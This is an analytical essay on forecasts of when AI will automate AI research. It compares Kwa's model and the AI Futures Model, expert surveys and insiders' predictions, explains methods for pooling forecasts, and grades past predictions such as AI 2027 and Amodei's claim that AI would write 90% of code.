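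The second equation alone gives a rough date. At the midpoints, AI can do 37.5% of the tasks, and a 17-fold increase in effective compute would raise a share of 50% to 73%. The odds that AI can do a given task start at 0.6 to 1 and have to rise 165-fold to reach 99 to 1. Each 17-fold increase in effective compute multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so reaching 99 to 1 takes 5.1 such increases, or about two million times as much effective compute. If software and compute together kept growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), AI would reach those odds in September 2031.

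Running both equations with every input at its midpoint gives a date of early 2033. Ideas become harder to find and compute growth slows, and automation only partly offsets this. If AI's uplift stayed at its January 2026 level, the date would be only about nine months later. Feedback from AI to AI research therefore has little effect on Kwa's date, which depends mostly on the growth of compute and how quickly that growth turns into automation.

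The table shows when AI reaches 99% automation for different starting uplifts and automation speeds, with the other inputs at their midpoints.

| Increase in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | Uplift of 1.33 in January 2026 | Uplift of 1.6 | Uplift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | mid-2029 | late 2028 | mid-2028 |
| 17-fold | early 2034 | early 2033 | early 2032 |
| 67-fold | early 2040 | early 2038 | mid-2036 |

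Changing the automation speed moves the date by nine years in the middle column. Changing the starting uplift moves it by two years in the middle row, and changing β from 0.3 to 1 moves it by about five. The disputed rate of algorithmic progress matters less. If software efficiency starts out growing threefold a year instead of fivefold, the date is about five months later, because ideas are also used up more slowly.

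When Kwa drew all the inputs at random, the median date was in the second half of 2032. By 2035, most runs produced 300 to 3,000 times as much research output. He concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it. That is too strong, because the slow end of his range for automation speed gives a later date even if progress doesn't stall. A commenter on the METR post called the model "implausibly confident" of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa replied that his overall view was more uncertain.

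Later evidence points to the faster runs in the table. Kwa estimated an uplift of 2.5 for spring 2026, whereas the midpoint run gives about 1.8 for May. Even a run that starts from an uplift of 2 reaches only 2.3 by then at the middle speed.

### The AI Futures Model

Kwa's model simplifies the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters by Kwa's count. It treats coding and research taste as separate skills and divides progress into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, and the second with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all AI R&D without people and whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. The third leads to superintelligence, which the forecasters define as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional at virtually all cognitive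 tasks.

In the first version, the forecasters used time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. They fitted a curve to METR's measurements of time horizon against effective compute, and chose the horizon an Automated Coder would need. The model then calculated when effective compute would reach the level that corresponds to that horizon on the curve, allowing for the speed-up from AI that had already automated part of the coding.

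Nobody knows how long a horizon is needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether a month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he first chose three years, then cut this to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shape of the curve matters just as much. The forecasters assumed that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. When each doubling was instead assumed to take the same amount, Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder became five years later, 2034. Kwa found that changing the one parameter that controls this effect could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

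The later stages depend on research taste, which the forecasters measure by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. They guess that the best researchers get about four times as much as the median researcher. They estimate how quickly AI's taste will improve from how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures. With Eli Lifland's inputs, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last in 38% of runs. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so continued fast progress also needs more compute or better coding.

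In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the time-horizon method and gave most weight to coding uplift instead. They assume that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, grows exponentially. A simplified version of the calculation is

months = D × log₂((U_target − 1) / (U_now − 1))

where D is the doubling time of the gain in months. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain then has to grow 19-fold, which takes 21 months, until May 2028. Raising the target to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The present uplift matters much more. Starting from 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, gives September 2027, while starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, gives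 spring 2030. Uplift is therefore a better basis for the forecast than the time horizon, because an error in the target does less harm. It is also harder to measure.

The forecasters then adjust the results by judgement. In December, Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. In April, the medians were mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, and the August update moved them slightly earlier.

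### The forecast of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the group's latest forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. All six forecasters now think this milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of it coming before 2029. The six also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

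METR's estimates imply that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast by November. Even Kokotajlo's August version of the model gave this less than a 4% chance. The forecasters kept the model and its distributions but discarded every run that did not match the 1.7 figure. In the remaining runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the median later, because it meant that AI's contribution had grown more slowly than in the typical remaining run.

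Discarding runs in this way treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. METR would not be surprised if the overall acceleration were only 1.3. Suppose METR's evidence is five times as likely if AI's effect is at least 1.7 as if it is smaller. Someone who gave an effect that large a 4% chance should then raise it to about 17%, not to the 100% implied by discarding the other runs. The forecasters can reply that the 4% came from a model they no longer fully trust, and they list possible reasons why it was wrong. But they then have less reason to trust the dates the model gives for the remaining runs.

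Simpler methods give some support to the simulation's dates. Extending recent trends in research taste, reported uplift and Anthropic's automation levels gives dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. However, these results are not independent of each other, because they rely heavily on METR's assessment or on what Anthropic reports about itself.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) questions the figure of 1.7. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but now thinks much of the acceleration probably came from extra compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. According to a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

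Tadepalli also doubts the reported uplift. If AI really made Anthropic's researchers work seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team to avoid going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies researchers working 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. The comparison leaves out the help that GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI may be behind Anthropic. Even so, someone who kept only the simulation runs that matched the 1.1 figure would get much later dates.

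In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and notes that small changes in acceleration can move the dates greatly.

### A curve that hardly needs data

In 2025, critics raised a more basic objection to the model behind AI 2027. In the model's main version, each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, and such a curve reaches infinity by a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings will fit within 45 months.

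When progress accelerates in this way, the starting point has little effect on the date. AI with a horizon of 15 minutes reaches one working month after 28 months. Starting from about one second, a thousandth as long, it takes 39 months. The delay is only 11 months, compared with 45 if every doubling took 4.5 months. The choice of an accelerating curve therefore largely determines the forecast date, regardless of the measurements.

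The forecasters later found other faults themselves. The 2025 model did not properly allow for ideas becoming harder to find, and a programming error exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to the smaller effect of automation, and one year each to slower growth in compute and staff, the need for experiment compute, and revised parameters. The old model's distribution of dates covered uncertainty about the inputs but not errors in the equations, so it was a less complete account of the uncertainty than it had seemed.

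Guesses can also agree with one another without being right. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had chosen the parameters for all three himself, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

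The forecasters defend modelling by arguing that anyone who forecasts AI has to weigh the same considerations, and that a model lets others inspect and replace each guess. The 2025 model supports this argument, because critics needed its published equations to show that its curve was nearly independent of the data. They could not have checked an intuitive forecast in this way. This is a good reason to publish models, but it does not make an unchecked model's dates more reliable than a considered guess.

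### Checks for a reader

1. **Which parameter drives the date?** Change each input across its plausible range while holding the others fixed, then change the shape of any curve that is being extrapolated. If one guess moves the date by a decade, as the automation speed nearly does in Kwa's model, the forecast is mainly a forecast of that quantity.

2. **What data could move it?** Kwa thinks his model cannot usefully be tested on the past, because AI automated little research before 2025. Current measurements can test it, however. Labour has so little weight in his equations that, for AI to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, the uplift would have to be nearly 40-fold at the midpoints, and at least ninefold anywhere in his ranges. Either METR's figure is too high or labour matters more than Kwa assumed. Repeated trials of uplift would help to settle this and would also show how fast automation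 is advancing.

3. **What does it rule out by construction?** Kwa leaves out complete automation and any separate effect of research taste, so his model cannot produce an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The AI Futures Model leaves out separate limits on data, which could make its dates too early, and the automation of chip-making, which could make its last stage too slow. As Tadepalli points out, it also treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that surpasses experts in every field as one more research milestone, although that step may need data from outside AI research.

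## Weighing what experts say

Six colleagues produced the AI Futures Project's November forecast, choosing the inputs and adjustments themselves. Surveying hundreds of people outside the group guards against its quirks and shows whether an idea that sounds extravagant has support among people who know the field. But a survey cannot supply evidence that nobody has. No company has ever fully automated its AI research, so the respondents have had no practice at predicting it. A survey of a thousand researchers measures their beliefs quite precisely, but they may all be wrong in the same direction.

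### Surveys and panels

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it asked 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do the same for every occupation. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. These dates are inconsistent, because an occupation is a set of tasks, and machines that can do every task can therefore do every occupation.

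*The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026), a paper self-published by Futures of Intelligence, uses a gap of this size to argue that most disputes about dates are disputes about definitions. But these two definitions hardly differ. More likely, many respondents had no settled view and formed one from whatever the question brought to mind, perhaps a clever program in one case and a world without jobs in the other.

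The 2023 dates are now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. Their median date for AI to solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standing was about 2054, which was 28 years too late, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, puts new questions to the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the group, which includes 339 experts, as well as members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). Because the panel stays the same, a shift in the results mostly reflects people changing their minds rather than a change in who was asked.

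The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results from the latest survey wave that included questions about dates, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

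The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40% (80% × 50%). The experts' figures imply a 60% chance by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These dates are for AGI, which requires much more than automating AI research. A system that could replace every AI researcher might still be bad at accounting. But anyone who expected automated research to set off an intelligence explosion would expect AGI soon afterwards, so most of the panel apparently doubts that such an explosion is near.

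The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are more closely related to AI research, but they are hard to reconcile with each other. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, doubling every seven months, but gave only even odds of it reaching eight hours by 2030. That implies a doubling every two and a half to three years after 2026. The expected slowdown in computing power growth is far too small to explain the difference. The two medians may reflect different experts, but it looks as though people based the near-term forecast on the trend and the long-term one on a general feeling that hard things take years. Superforecasters were more consistent, expecting the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028.

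In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the world's hyperscale data centres (those of at least 100 megawatts) to reach a total of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Superforecasters expected 86. OpenAI alone would need about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028 to keep up its recent growth, so the panel was in effect predicting that growth in compute would slow markedly. Some members thought the build-out was a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue without more staff.

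None of these questions is about whether automation would speed up AI progress. METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters about this in a pilot survey with the institute. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

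The superforecasters and experts then answered again, assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' was almost unchanged at 20.5%. Most of their disagreement was therefore about whether AI would soon manage such projects, rather than what would follow if it did. Better scores on day-long tasks would have changed few forecasts, since many participants already expected them. The pilot is more useful than most surveys because it identifies an observation that ought to change a forecast.

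The pilot had so few participants that one person could shift a median, and METR treats the results as only suggestive. Its "threefold" threshold is relative to the pace of 2018 to 2024. Epoch AI's capability index was already rising about twice as fast in 2024 and 2025 as before, so if that index is a fair guide to effective compute, the threshold is well below three times the recent pace.

The two groups still disagreed widely about the consequences. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5% for each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the newest wave, from June and July 2026, and suggests that the wider panel is closer to the superforecasters. Even if AI progress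 is rapid, the panel's median expert expects advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050.

### How company researchers and academics differ

To find the reasons behind such differences, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviewees included seven people who worked at leading AI companies, four who used to, and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described the same path, in which AI first masters coding and then takes over more and more of the research.

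Company researchers mostly thought that steady improvement would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often saw obstacles that only new ideas could remove. Fifteen people, both optimists and sceptics, distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI could produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

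The interviewees also explained why the groups differ. One former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen objections raised two and four years ago turn out to be false. Academics described scepticism as part of their culture, and one said that talk of an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, which need to impress investors.

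Only the first of these explanations is a reason to give company researchers more weight. Former employees offer a rough test, since they have worked inside a company but no longer depend on it for a salary. Their views were mixed, but there were only four of them, and some may still own shares.

### What prominent insiders predict

Three insiders' predictions circulate widely, often as if they were about the same event.

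| Who and when | What they predict | Date and probability |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic, May 2026 | A frontier model can train its own successor without human involvement | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years, with no probability |

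Only Clark's prediction is about AI research. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) argues that AI can already do much of the engineering and that most progress comes from engineering. He gives only a 30% chance of automation by the end of 2027 because he thinks research also needs some creativity, which AI has not yet shown in a major way. He gives a 60% chance by the end of 2028, so if automation has not happened by the end of 2027, the chance that it happens in 2028 is 43% (30 ÷ 70). If 2028 also passes without it, Clark would conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency. His remaining 40% therefore covers some much later dates, and a plan based on his forecast should not treat failure in 2028 as a short delay.

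Legg's 65% is a provisional estimate that the news site Digg reported in November. His standard is lower and broader than Clark's, since most people could not do AI research but can do many things that an AI researcher's job never requires. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarizes an earlier interview in which Legg gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028.

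Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, expects something much like full AGI in 2028 or 2029. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that earlier in 2026 Hassabis gave a range of three to five years, though other outlets give different figures. Unless Legg has also shortened his interval, their forecasts are several years apart, even though their headline numbers look alike.

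The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They agree that AI is on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. They give no probability and stress how uncertain the consequences are. The paper is a statement of shared concern, so people who disagreed had no reason to sign it. Clark is also an author, so anyone who counts both the paper and his 60% estimate counts him twice.

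### Defects and corrections

Wording can mislead even the people who run a survey. The institute first reported that its average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The forum writer titotal pointed out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel would choose it if progress were rapid, and 20% would choose it if progress were not. If that expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, they should answer 36%. Under the same assumptions, an expert who answers 23% gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

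The institute corrected its text but defended the question, arguing that nobody can score a forecast of "rapid progress" unless somebody later rules on whether it happened. That is a good reason to ask about the panel's votes, but not to leave out the direct question. titotal recommends asking both. The 23% is still unreliable after the correction, because at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question and nobody knows how many others did.

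A commenter on the same post thought the panel's "slow" scenario was already too fast. In it, household robots can make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, whereas the median forecast on the platform Metaculus was mid-2032 for a reliable general household robot. A slowest option that is already so fast may bias every answer towards faster progress. Readers can check the full question and its answer options, and give little weight to a result that changes greatly under another reasonable wording.

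A low response rate is harder to correct for. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, of whom 20 ranked automated research among the most urgent risks. The share among all 182 would be 11% if none of the other 157 agreed, and 97% if all of them did. The team also found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", so the invitations were not neutral. The interviews are good evidence of why researchers hold their views but poor evidence of how many hold them, and Field and colleagues do not claim a consensus.

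Knowledge of AI is also different from skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters saw a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while domain experts saw a 9% chance. The Institute found the two groups equally accurate overall on 38 shorter-term questions that have since been settled. That result gives no reason to prefer either group, so it is safer to treat the gap between their estimates as part of the uncertainty.

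Skill at forecasting one subject may not transfer to another. Nardo argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that people who predicted AI capabilities well by trusting trend lines have a much worse record on politics and the economy. Someone who was right about benchmarks deserves less trust on whether governments will slow AI development or investors will keep funding it.

Insiders see unpublished results, but their companies raise money on high expectations. An insider's position counts for more when the case depends on private information. Clark bases his case mainly on public data, so outsiders can check it, and his position at Anthropic adds little. Todd's cruder correction is to read a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. Applying this to Hassabis's forecast gives two to nine years, though Todd derived the rule from much shorter predictions.

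Experts also rely on one another's work and on the same evidence. Clark's essay uses METR's time horizons, the expectations of METR's Ajeya Cotra and Anthropic's own tests. Several of the people Field and colleagues interviewed mentioned the growth in task length, and Chan and colleagues use Anthropic's figures. If METR's tasks exaggerate what AI can do, all of these people may be too optimistic. A forecaster should therefore count the separate pieces of evidence behind a set of opinions, because there are usually far fewer of them than there are people who hold the opinions.

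### Forecasting platforms and AI forecasters

Forecasting platforms avoid some of these problems by scoring their users or letting them bet. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million settled questions from four platforms, with horizons from hours to years. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although the forecasts were biased in some very important areas. This record is a better reason to trust forecasts about elections and interest rates than a forecast of something that has never happened.

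AI systems now compete on the same kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases its conclusion on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that conclusion, partly because an AI that relies on market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but its point also matters for pooling forecasts, because ten AI forecasters that read the same prices provide little more evidence than one.

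In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI forecasts as well as the best people on ordinary questions, but he considers it unknown how far this success extends to unusual ones, including conditional questions such as those in METR's pilot.

FutureSearch (2026), which runs an AI forecaster, shows how much forecasts about automating AI research can depend on the rules for settling the question. One of its questions resolves yes only if OpenAI announces a system that it explicitly describes as tackling research problems "on its own". Under a clarification of November 14, nothing OpenAI had announced by then qualified. A similar question concerns Google DeepMind's internal alert threshold for automated machine-learning research, which Google could cross without having to disclose it. A low probability on either question may reflect only the company's caution in public, so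 it does not contradict Clark's 60%, which concerns what a model can do.

### Pooling four forecasts

Suppose four people estimate the probability that a frontier model will be able to train its successor unaided by the end of 2028, and their answers are 5%, 20%, 30% and 60%. The median is 25%, halfway between the middle two.

The other common method converts each probability p into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

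If four people give probabilities of 5%, 20%, 30% and 60%, their log-odds are −2.94, −1.39, −0.85 and 0.41. These average −1.19, which converts back to 23%, close to the median of 25%. But averaging log-odds is sensitive to extreme answers. If the most sceptical person says 0.1% instead of 5%, the average falls to 10% while the median stays at 25%. Averaging makes sense if that person has a strong reason for such confidence, and the median is safer if they only meant "very unlikely". In METR's pilot, participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, so the choice of method could matter a great deal.

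Copied opinions distort both methods. If two more people read the 60% forecaster's essay and adopt its figure, the median rises from 25% to 45% and the log-odds average from 23% to 34%, even though the added forecasts contain no new evidence. Counting the three as one person restores the original results.

Partial overlap is more common and harder to see. Treat each answer as the log-odds that the evidence really supports, plus an error. The four values have a standard deviation s of 1.39. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average is s/√n, or 0.69 for four people, which gives a range of 13% to 38%. But if all four rely on the same flawed benchmark, part of the error is common to everyone and does not average out. The standard error is then

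√(shared variance + s²/n)

In the table, the shared and individual errors are assumed to have the same variance. The table also includes a survey of 100 people with the same average and spread. Each range extends one standard error on either side of the average.

| Forecasters | Range with independent errors | Range with a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% to 38% | 6% to 59% |
| 100 | 21% to 26% | 7% to 55% |

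The larger survey seems decisive if the experts' errors are independent, but its 96 additional opinions hardly help if the experts share an error. The spread of the answers doesn't show how large a shared error is, because that error shifts every answer in the same direction. The best available guide is how far off similar groups have been in the past.

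## Checking forecasts against what happened

Few forecasts about the automation of AI research have reached their target dates, and most of those that have are about intermediate steps. They still give some idea of how far off forecasters tend to be, and in which direction.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI set September 2026 as its target date for an intern-level research assistant. On September 6, 2026, it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal.

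Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and made the measurements by which it judged itself. The article also points out how limited the definition is, since it covers well-defined tasks that take days rather than months and that a person steers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the agents' running time shows how much work OpenAI gives them, not how many researchers they could replace.

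These are fair criticisms, but the claim is probably true because the definition is so easy to satisfy, requiring no particular success rate and allowing human help. According to Redwood Research, public models were already doing months of useful software work in early 2026 after an hour or two of written guidance. The forecast therefore counts as correct, but that is little evidence of how good the agents are.

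The goal for March 2028 will be harder to score unless OpenAI names the tasks, the success rate and an outside judge in advance. A voluntary slowdown would also complicate scoring, because if OpenAI slowed down and missed the date, the miss would not show whether the technical forecast was wrong. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects and hopes that such slowdowns will become common.

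### Amodei's 90%

In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months. He did not make clear whose code he meant or how to measure the share.

When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction, and it gave an F. A chatbot's verdict is weak evidence, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* also concluded that October that the prediction had failed, even when applied only to Anthropic's code. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent, said AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) said in March that AI might well be writing 90% of all new lines of code, but called Amodei's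 remarks too facile.

Anthropic's own count is a better basis for scoring the prediction than Cherny's remark. Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. If it followed an S-curve from 3% to 80% between those dates, it would have passed 90% around August 2026, 17 months after the prediction and nearly three times the longest time Amodei gave. The error fits Todd's rule of reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. Claude's share passed 80% within eight months of the F, so anyone who took that grade as a sign that AI coding had stalled would also have been wrong.

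### AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, made many checkable predictions. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), measure how fast events have progressed relative to the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. At a pace of 50%, progress that takes one month in the scenario takes two months in reality. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. The table shows some individual results, including later ones from the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

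| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lag of the best Chinese models, mid-2026 | About six months | About seven months |
| China consolidates its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
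| Leading company secure against crime syndicates and insiders, mid-2026 | Yes | No |

The overall grade depends on how the predictions are combined. Lifland and Kokotajlo's 65% is based on averages over categories, while a simple average over individual predictions gives 75% and the median is 84%. The grade for a single prediction can also depend on which forecast curve it is compared with. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of one central trajectory from the 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve the forecasters originally published, which contained an error.

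In August the group raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from a change of method, because the group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been surprisingly slow.

The grade for research speed changed the most. In August the forecasters thought AI's speedup of research was much further behind the scenario than their other measures were. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. If both were right, the speedup would have advanced by more than eight months of the scenario in three months. Most of the reversal therefore probably comes from the new measurement, and a later measurement could reverse it again.

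Few outsiders have graded these forecasts. FutureSearch (2025) reviewed the scenario after six months, but it had co-written the original timelines forecast, in which it expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as its co-authors expected. Its review favoured the slower forecast and quoted Andrej Karpathy's complaint that the bottleneck for coding agents was "Actually making it work". Two months later, Karpathy tried newer agents and changed his mind.

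### Forecasts that were too slow

The largest known forecasting error is in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize standing was about 2054. AI solved one less than two years after the survey, about a sixteenth of the expected wait. A single early success does not refute a forecast that gave it some chance, but such a large error in the median forecast of more than 1,000 researchers suggests that they made a common mistake.

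Patel was also surprised. In 2023 he asked Amodei why models that knew so much had not made discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. Three years later, AI was producing hundreds of important mathematical results this way.

Forecasts about software have erred in the same direction. By early 2026, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 at least some of the time, though only four reliably. METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, so it may never be possible to score forecasts of the 2026 time horizon precisely.

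According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimated that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering made overall progress about 1.15 times as fast. METR then measured a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, of which AI's share is about 1.7-fold.

Greenblatt's forecast looks clearly too low for Anthropic. But METR's figure falls to 1.4 when all developers' models are included. If AI also caused 80% of that increase, its effect would be 1.32, just above the top of Greenblatt's range. How far the forecast missed therefore depends on which of the two conflicting measurements is right, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

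### What moved the forecasts

A revised forecast is evidence about AI only if something in the world caused the revision. The main revisions since late 2025 had different causes.

| Date | Forecaster | Revision | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | Full coding automation three to five years later | A new model |
| First quarter of 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 | Better AI models, which also led him to lower the time horizon he required |
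| February to March 2026 | Greenblatt | Full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% | AI's success on very large software tasks |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Automated Coder slightly earlier | New methods that gave similar dates |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 (Kokotajlo had given even odds of it before 2029) | METR's report on Anthropic |
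| November 2026 | Patel | Superintelligence by 2030, instead of most of a decade away | AI's results in mathematics, and an argument that AI research is similar |

The AI Futures Project said in December that improvements to its model had changed its views more than new evidence had. Lifland's median moved less than the model's, from 2030 to mid-2032 for a slightly easier milestone. He had distrusted the old model and had already adjusted its date later himself. If the group's November forecast is right, correcting faults in the model moved its dates further from the truth. The old model's errors would then have partly cancelled out other errors that nobody had noticed.

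Greenblatt's revision in Redwood Research's spring post rests more on evidence. Several new models had exceeded his expectations, and he had seen agents complete software projects that would take people months or years. He raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from 15% to 30%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. He therefore in effect treated this evidence as about 2.4 times as likely if full automation was coming by then as if it was not. He also warned that his estimates were unstable, and in the week before publishing them he had moved them somewhat later just by thinking more.

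Patel's revision is harder to classify. The results in mathematics are new evidence, but they affect his forecast only because he argues that AI research resembles mathematics. Someone who rejects that argument has little reason to make the same revision.

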